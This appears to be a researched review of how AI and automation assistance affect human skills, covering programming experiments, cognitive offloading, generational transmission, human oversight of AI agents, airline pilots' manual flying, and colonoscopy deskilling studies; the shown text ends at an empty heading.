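# Effects of Widespread AI Assistance on Human Thinking Across Generations

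## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Researchers in psychology, medicine, education and computer science study how AI assistance affects human thinking. The concern behind this research is that people who hand a mental task to a machine get less practice at it and may lose the skill, and that people who grow up with the machine may never learn it. Earlier generations had similar worries about writing, calculators and satellite navigation. AI extends the worry to more skills, because one chatbot can draft a letter, solve an equation and write a computer program. Researchers want to know how large such losses are, whether they can build up over generations, and whether they extend to the judgment people need to check the AI.

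Suppose a junior programmer has to add a feature to a website. She describes it to a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program's files directly. The agent makes the changes, and she accepts them after seeing that the page works. She has finished sooner than she would have alone, perhaps with a better result, so her performance on the task has improved. But she hasn't become more skilled, because she hasn't worked out how the files fit together, and she will have less knowledge to rely on if the agent is unavailable or wrong next month.

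Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, ran an experiment close to this. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to put the program together themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about the code they had just handed in, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for. Of the 27 agent users, 25 copied the task description into the prompt at some point. The students recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent.

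In the last task, both groups had to extend their programs without the agent, and the agent users did no worse. They knew their code less well but had better code to build on. The study covers a single session and tests whether students understood one program, not whether they became worse programmers. Its most useful result for understanding long-term effects may be that, with the agent, students with weak backgrounds handed in work as accurate as that of students with strong ones, so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished game could not have told them apart.

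### Offloading, delegation and missing skills

Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for using something outside the head, such as a list, a map or an AI system, to reduce the mental work a task needs. It is ordinary and mostly harmless. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) gives examples as simple as counting on the fingers, tilting the head to read rotated text and writing a note. How much people offload depends a good deal on the time and effort involved. According to *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people fall back on their own memory when an external aid is slower or harder to use, and turn to the aid when it gets easier. A chatbot that answers in seconds makes offloading easy for many tasks where it used to be difficult or impossible.

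*Delegation* is the form of offloading in which the AI does all or most of the task and the person takes the result. Using a calendar reminder is offloading but not delegation, because the person still plans the week. *Outsourcing cognition* similarly distinguishes "assistive" aids, which prompt a person's own memory, from "substitutive" ones, which supply the answer and can leave people thinking they understand more than they do. This is a proposed classification and not a measurement, but it explains why we can learn little about chatbot-written essays from evidence about shopping lists.

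Finding out how delegation affects a person requires measuring their *unaided performance*, which is how well they do a task without the tool. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes the basic design, in which participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then solved more with AI available on request, then worked without it again. Those who had asked for AI did worse in the final phase than those who had not. People who ask for help may differ from people who don't, so that comparison alone cannot prove that the help caused the worse performance. Still, testing people without AI before and after they use it is much more informative than recording only how well they do with it.

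Poor unaided performance can have two different causes. *Skill atrophy* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, which much of the literature calls "deskilling". *Failure to acquire* means never developing the skill, because a tool did the work that would have taught it. Medical writers often call this "never-skilling", and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", in which a clinician learns something false from unchecked AI output. The same article points out that expertise is uneven. A doctor with decades of experience can still be a beginner with an unfamiliar condition, so failure to acquire can affect experienced professionals as well as students.

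*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they had a favourable view of AI. Automation bias does not require any loss of skill, since even an expert can accept a wrong answer on the first day with a new system. A study that finds people missing AI errors therefore does not show that they have become less able. Researchers need to test unaided performance separately to find that out.

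### What one generation hands to the next

When one generation loses a skill, the loss reaches the next only if something passes it on. Suppose every working programmer forgot how to debug. Their children would not be born worse at it, because losing a skill through disuse does not change the genes that parents pass on. If universities and employers kept training newcomers as before, the next cohort would learn to debug, and the loss would end with the programmers who had forgotten.

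The obvious candidates are the things newcomers do inherit: teachers, curricula, jobs, tools and other people's expectations. Software development shows how AI might change several of these at once. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) includes the complaint that students get fewer of the experiences that build a conceptual understanding of software, because AI now generates so much of the code. According to *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), the tasks people most often delegate to AI include scripts, simple database operations and small clean-ups of existing code, which companies once gave to interns and juniors. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes employers who once expected basic coding skill and let juniors develop from there, but who increasingly expect new hires to arrive fluent with AI.

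Biologists call the broader pattern *niche construction*, the process by which organisms change their environment and so change the conditions in which their descendants develop and are selected. *An introduction to niche construction theory* gives examples such as nests, burrows, mounds, and plants that alter the shade and nutrients around them. Offspring inherit these altered surroundings, a process called ecological inheritance. Humans construct niches on an enormous scale, and *Children and innovation* applies the idea to objects: a child is born among things that earlier people made, some of which have lasted for generations. Schools and chatbots are also part of a child's niche.

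*Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* distinguishes two ways a changed niche can affect people. It can alter how each person develops, or which inherited traits lead to more surviving offspring. If a school drops long division, every pupil in it develops differently from that year on, but natural selection is involved only if the change also affects who has children and how many. Nearly all the current worry about AI concerns development. Biologists disagree about how much of evolution niche construction explains. *THE NICHE CONSTRUCTION PERSPECTIVE* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), a collaboration between an advocate and a group of sceptics, sets out that dispute. Whichever side is right, people grow up in surroundings their predecessors altered.

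*Dual inheritance* is the theory that humans inherit through both genes and culture, and that each affects the evolution of the other. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* defines culture as the knowledge, beliefs and skills that people acquire from one another through teaching, imitation and other means. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* explains that genetic evolution produced the mental mechanisms people use to learn from others, and that what they learn in turn affects genetic evolution. *Not by Selection Alone* describes the outcomes of this process as mostly adaptive but occasionally maladaptive.

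### Practice, culture and genes work at different speeds

AI could change human ability most quickly through what people practice within their own lifetimes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people performed worse unaided after only about ten minutes of AI help. Because the effect appeared so quickly and participants also gave up more often, it may be mostly a drop in effort, and it could fade just as quickly. Established skills should take longer to weaken, from weeks to years. Any such loss is confined to the individual, and renewed practice may repair it.

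Cultural transmission between cohorts takes decades because it depends on how careers progress. A student who never learns a skill at twenty may be responsible for teaching it at forty-five. The effects may appear sooner in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, warns that organisations which stop hiring juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives a similar timetable, in which a junior whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior-level design work until 2030–2035. It also cites a Stanford finding that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022.

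These dates come from estimates of how long juniors take to become seniors, and nobody has yet observed the predicted shortage. The dates could be wrong if firms notice the problem and start training people some other way, or if work in the 2030s no longer requires the skills that today's seniors have. The fall in employment is not conclusive evidence either, since employers cut junior hiring for many reasons. But the timetable does show that any damage AI is doing to the training of newcomers will be hard to see in senior work for years, because the people doing that work learned it before the tools arrived.

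Genetic selection is far slower and needs many generations. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who calls cultural evolution the "central force" behind human genetic evolution over hundreds of thousands of years or longer. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a small fraction of one human generation ago, so no study could have detected a genetic effect of AI by now. For such an effect to occur, AI would have to change which people have more surviving children, consistently and for a very long time. Any claim about this route rests on theory and on evidence from much older technologies.

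### What overseeing an AI asks of a person

*Human oversight* means people's ability to notice that an AI system is wrong or harmful and to correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act makes it a main safeguard for high-risk systems. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an overseer under the Act should monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and be able to intervene or to override or disregard that output.

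That is a lot to ask of someone watching an AI agent. The agent may take dozens of steps, each with its own plan, tools and results, faster than anyone can read them. When it stops to ask for permission, the overseer has to judge the step as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of what came before and what might follow. In practice people develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and click yes. They connect this to industrial automation, where the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. Developers also often train AI models on human feedback, so the next system could learn what people find acceptable from careless approvals.

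*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) separates the skills a programmer needs to supervise AI-written code from those that are merely useful for producing it. To supervise, she needs to debug code that fails, read code to see what it does before anyone runs it, and understand the underlying concepts well enough to judge whether the design is sound. Remembering the exact syntax of a function matters much less because the AI can supply it, so she might forget a good deal of syntax and still supervise well. But people have traditionally learned to read and debug code by writing it, so delegating the writing also takes away practice in the skills needed to supervise it. Experiments have to establish, task by task, how far this affects verification capacity, the skill of detecting a given kind of error without the usual automated check.

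Bengio and colleagues are more guarded than Mitchell and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report* places the possible weakening of critical thinking among the risks to human autonomy, by which it means the ability to set and act on goals that reflect one's own values. A person who cannot evaluate the advice she receives is, in that sense, less in charge of her own decisions. The report's evidence includes a clinical study in which doctors detected fewer tumours without AI after it was introduced, and a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking behaviours lower. The second finding is a correlation between self-reports, and it could just as well mean that people who dislike effortful thinking use more AI. The report calls this research "nascent". It also mentions the argument that weaker decision-making could impair oversight of AI in critical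 sectors, and that many individual losses might together cross a threshold and affect society as a whole. It describes such possibilities as "highly speculative" and says there are no methods yet for measuring them.

### Erosion, reallocation or gain

Mitchell and colleagues give the clearest statement of the view that AI use causes *lasting erosion*. They argue that it wears away the skills oversight depends on, and that current products speed this up by rewarding quick approval. Their position paper combines findings from aviation, psychology and software into one causal argument, and each step has better support than the argument as a whole.

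Others see a *harmless reallocation* of effort. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that external aids can form part of an "extended mind", and *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* applies this idea to how people divide remembering between their heads and their devices. If the thinker is the person plus the phone, then a test without the phone is a bit like judging a carpenter without a saw. People in many trades have rightly dropped old skills. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a shift in which a physician's core competence moves from memorising facts to validating what the AI produces, though it lists deskilling and never-skilling as equally possible paths. It is unclear whether anyone could validate a diagnosis without knowing much of what the old training had them memorise. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining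 our skills?*, reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The third view is that AI brings a *net gain* in what people can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9% described doing work they could not do before. Many said they had learned new skills. These are the developers' own accounts, from inside a company that sells AI coding tools, and nobody tested what they could do unaided. The accounts are still useful, because experiments that take the AI away cannot measure the value of a project that someone would never have attempted without it. Some firmer support comes from a field study described in Tsipursky's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes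 It* (2026), which suggests that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI. Tsipursky also describes a field study in which students did worse once they lost the AI.

All of these views may be true of different people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, and distinguishes users who let AI replace their practice from users who add AI to it. Programmers in the two groups can produce the same work but come away with different skills. The study links a pattern in users' practice records to AI use. Ordinary users who showed this pattern tended to improve more slowly, but the same was not true of users who had made it onto the rosters of elite contests. This is probably because those contests ban AI and so select people who kept practising.

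Nobody knows which kind of user is more common. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes this to what it calls the "stock–formation gap". Records of workplace AI use cover vast numbers of people, but they mostly show how workers use skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are forming new skills, but only on a far smaller scale than that of current AI use. The paper therefore claims only that the data that companies and governments now watch would be a poor way to find out whether AI is eroding learning at scale, not that it is doing so.

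## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for much longer than anyone has worked with chatbots. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, and a flight management computer follows a route that the pilots enter before departure. The pilots spend most of the flight watching these systems and have to take over if one fails. Psychologists have therefore had decades to study whether people who supervise a machine keep the skills to do its work themselves.

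### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known reasons to doubt it. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and step in when it goes wrong.

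Operators who take over from automation need skills that they used to maintain through routine work. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the process settles at the new level. Beginners overshoot in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge argued that this sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for years may have become a beginner again. Operators also need to know how the process behaves to diagnose a fault. People learn this properly only by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it less easily the less they use it. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average.

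Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask a person to check a computer's decisions if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person.

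She proposed that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training should teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

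*The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained. We can predict from Bainbridge's argument that skill will decline, but not by how much or which skills will decline first. Studies of pilots provide some evidence on both.

### Pilots in the simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The team switched off different automated systems in turn. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

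The pilots' hand flying held up fairly well. In one condition they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot which way to steer. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this way, but during the arrival the group strayed significantly from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed seven of 48 speed targets by more than 10 knots, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

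The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner and colleagues asked them to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which all 16 had learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

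The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When one altimeter gave false readings, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures. The pilots were good at noticing a problem but much worse at working out what it was, which is a useful distinction for anyone overseeing an automated system.

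Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots' minds wandered about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This is only suggestive, because the study had 16 volunteers and inattentive people may make more errors even if they have kept up their skills.

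A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe provides better evidence of forgetting. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight declined significantly.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. They flew a crosswind approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and then had to abandon the landing. All had just passed their annual licence check, but an examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but not an example to others. Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance.

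Recent practice did matter, as pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed. The average was three approaches. The correlation between the number of approaches and variation in speed was −0.44 after allowing for total hours, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of the weaker links are probably due to chance. Of the pilots, 77% thought that flying highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse.

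Long-haul pilots get even less practice because they land so rarely. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline scheduled nearly all of them to take part, so the sample was not made up of confident volunteers. After the autopilot failed, seven of the captains strayed outside the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the first officers. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a simulator of a much heavier aircraft.

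*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated some of these factors by comparing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total experience or time since flight school.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that hand flying stays mostly intact because the studies used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being 300 feet off altitude, while the others also measured small deviations and corrections. A pilot can fly less smoothly than before and still fly safely, but the captains who broke licensing limits show that the decline isn't always harmless.

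Apart from the 1971 experiment, all of these studies are cross-sectional: they compare different people at one time, so they can't show that any particular pilot got worse. Ebbatson's better performers may have flown more manual approaches because they were already good at them. Haslbeck and Hoermann chose their pilots at random, but nobody had randomly assigned those pilots to long-haul or short-haul work. Long-haul pilots also lack practice partly because their flights are long, so the comparison shows the effect of landing less often more clearly than the effect of the autopilot. A stronger study would test the same pilots repeatedly as their amount of practice changed.

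The pilots in these studies had learned to fly by hand before automation took over most of the work, so the evidence is about losing a skill, not failing to acquire it. The experiments therefore did not test Bainbridge's worry about a later generation that never had the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand flying may no longer hold if flight schools put less emphasis on basic skills.

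### Advice, audits and practice minimums

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded at first with advice. Its alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and, when the workload was low, on normal flights.

Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA estimated automation was in use for 90% of flight time but had no method for finding out how often pilots flew manually. The FAA had also not determined whether airlines were offering more manual flying since the alert. The audit also cited a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots' average scores on basic manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4.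 Only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, although an earlier official study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents.

By 2017 the FAA had added six manual manoeuvres to required training, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, which had given Casner's pilots so much trouble. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time. It advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them. The simulator studies linked recent practice to better flying but didn't establish how much practice is enough, so they couldn't justify a quota. The agency's longer guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), was also a recommendation.

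The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its advice in June 2025. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) describes airline policies ranging from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive manual flying on commercial flights. It wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise and to check flight data for any increase in deviations. The advice is still voluntary, and the agency judged that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive.

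Ebbatson describes an accident that helps explain the caution. The crew of an Airbus A321 decided to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was fairly good. They set up the flight director incorrectly, noticed the mistake and turned it off. The pilot then couldn't keep the approach stable, and the tail hit the runway. Investigators concluded that inadequate manual flying skill had contributed significantly. Practising on real flights may be riskiest for the pilots who most need practice, which is a good reason to do some of it in simulators.

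US regulators set binding practice minimums for airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter, actually doing the operator's job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary.

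The nuclear rule requires far more time, and its yearly practice of abnormal events is closer to what Bainbridge recommended. But hours on shift are a rough measure of practice, since an operator may spend many of them watching a plant run normally. The pilots' rule counts landings, which are more hands-on, but three landings do little to maintain the ability to navigate without a computer or diagnose a failed instrument. They may not be enough to maintain hand flying either. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested long-haul captains who were landing at more than three times the minimum US rate, and a quarter of them still strayed outside licensing limits. Besides meeting the landing rule, pilots have regular simulator sessions and proficiency checks.

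### Lost skill and lost safety

Flying became much safer over the decades in which pilots came to fly less by hand. EASA worries about manual skill but considers automation's contribution to safety substantial, because it makes routine procedures more precise, leaves fewer opportunities for error and frees pilots to monitor the flight. The US auditors also link the country's safety record to better automated systems and better training in their use. Neither estimates how much of the improvement is due to automation.

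Accidents aren't a clear measure of the harm done by lost skill either. In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. Investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation, monitored the airspeed poorly and let it drop, and failed to abandon the landing properly. Weak manual skill may have contributed, but so did confusion about what the automation was doing, and more hand flying might not have prevented that confusion.

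Automation can make passengers safer even if it makes pilots less skilled. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that pilots once had to rescue one flight in 100 by hand and failed in one rescue out of 1,000. That would mean one accident in every 100,000 flights. Automation then reduces the need for a rescue to one flight in 10,000, but pilots who are out of practice now fail in one rescue out of 100. The accident rate falls to one in a million flights, a tenth of what it was, even though pilots are ten times more likely to fail when a rescue is needed.

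The gain depends on the automation staying reliable. If emergencies became as common as they used to be and pilots had not regained their skill, there would be one accident per 10,000 flights, ten times the rate before automation.

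## Colonoscopy with AI: one study that found skill loss and one that did not

Colonoscopy researchers, unlike most who studied pilots, have tested the same doctors before and after automation arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them.

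The usual measure of how well a doctor does this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes ten-year data that suggest this protection lasts. But the rate also depends on the patients, because men and older people have more adenomas.

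The AI analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It can't flag a polyp that never comes into view, so the doctor still has to steer the camera and expose the whole lining. The doctor also decides what to remove, so this is offloading rather than delegation. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without.

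### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres installed AI in late 2021 for a trial, and from then on the doctors had it on some days and not on others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was installed and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation.

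The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or very large. After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds ratio was 0.69, meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma (examinations with one divided by examinations without) fell by about 31%.

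Because the study compared detection before and after AI was introduced, other changes over the same period could be mistaken for an effect of AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to take other patients from the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas than those examined in the autumn. Adjusting for age and sex removes only part of such a difference, and the reason for referral was missing from the records of over a third of patients. The two periods also fell in different seasons, and the study had no comparison clinics without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

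The examinations done with AI make it more plausible that the patients differed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection by several percentage points, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have lost skill, with the AI making up for only part of the loss.

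Budzyń and colleagues suggest another reading, that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. A later trial makes it unlikely that this explains the whole benefit. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the US Veterans Health Administration gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without them.

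The Polish doctors may also have been busier. The count of examinations overstates the increase in their workload, because it includes only diagnostic examinations and the screening examinations had stopped. Tiredness may not matter much. The Montreal study *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* found that doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate was about 40% both early and late in their working day. Rushing is harder to rule out, because Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope.

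Withdrawal times would also have helped test the researchers' explanation, which is about effort as much as ability. They think doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If that is right, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but weren't searching as hard, and a lapse in effort might be much quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

The fall was very uneven. The five female doctors' combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' combined rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. This may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression explains the overall fall only if the doctors as a group had been lucky in the autumn.

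In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) uses "signal" for evidence from a single study or from a design as open to confounding as the Polish study's. The term seems about right here, because the Polish result is a good reason to look for skill loss but doesn't establish how much of the fall AI caused.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after losing access to it. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

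The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Doctors estimated the size by eye, using an instrument for scale, and didn't need a pathologist to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma. This measure is easier to collect than the adenoma detection rate, but researchers have done less to validate it, and it leaves out the smallest adenomas.

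The inexperienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The improvement with AI was statistically significant. The final rate was higher than the first mostly because three doctors with low rates did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. When the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, they found no clear lasting gain (the odds ratio for after versus before was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34).

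The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for after versus before was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a later rate between about 23% and 31%, so the data are compatible with a loss of five points, nearly as large as the loss in the Polish study, or with a small gain.

The two studies may not disagree. A test of the difference between the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 and the Norwegian 0.93 gives a p-value of about 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes, but it would be a mistake to treat one as having refuted the other.

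Results also varied widely between doctors, which the averages do not show. The table gives the results for the six experienced doctors, with the number of examinations in brackets.

| Experienced doctor | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.1% (216) | 34.3% (213) | 28.5% (260) |
| B | 37.3% (83) | 35.0% (103) | 38.3% (107) |
| C | 11.6% (95) | 13.0% (100) | 9.4% (117) |
| D | 28.6% (325) | 20.5% (312) | 25.1% (255) |
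| E | 14.3% (91) | 22.0% (100) | 27.7% (47) |
| F | 29.4% (265) | 31.9% (260) | 31.3% (259) |

Detection rates fell for three of the experienced doctors and rose for three, while among the inexperienced doctors three fell, two rose and two stayed about the same. Doctor A's drop of almost eight percentage points would be worrying if it were real, and doctor E's rate nearly doubled, but chance could explain both changes. A doctor whose true rate stays at 30% will see a difference of 13 points or more between two batches of 100 examinations about one time in 20. Detection rates can therefore reveal a decline across a large group of doctors but are a poor way to tell whether a particular doctor has got worse.

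### Why the results may differ

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse in effort, since doctors who expect to have AI again soon may search less carefully without it. The Polish design is closer to a one-day AI outage at a hospital, while the Norwegian design is a better test of lasting loss.

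But doctors in Japan who also alternated between working with and without AI showed no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in unaided examinations, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. Over three years, though, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

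The studies also measured different outcomes, which may help explain their different results. In Poland, doctors found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, as often after AI was introduced as before, at about six per 100 examinations. If they were mainly missing tiny adenomas, the measure used in Norway wouldn't have detected the decline.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it.

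Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one had no comparison group that went without AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors did their final examinations an average of 17 months after their first ones, and what they learned in between could have offset a loss of skill. Their patients in the final phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so polyps should have been easier to find. The odds ratio of 1.03 doesn't adjust for these differences. These problems weaken the study's evidence against skill loss among trainees.

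### Doctors who learned with AI

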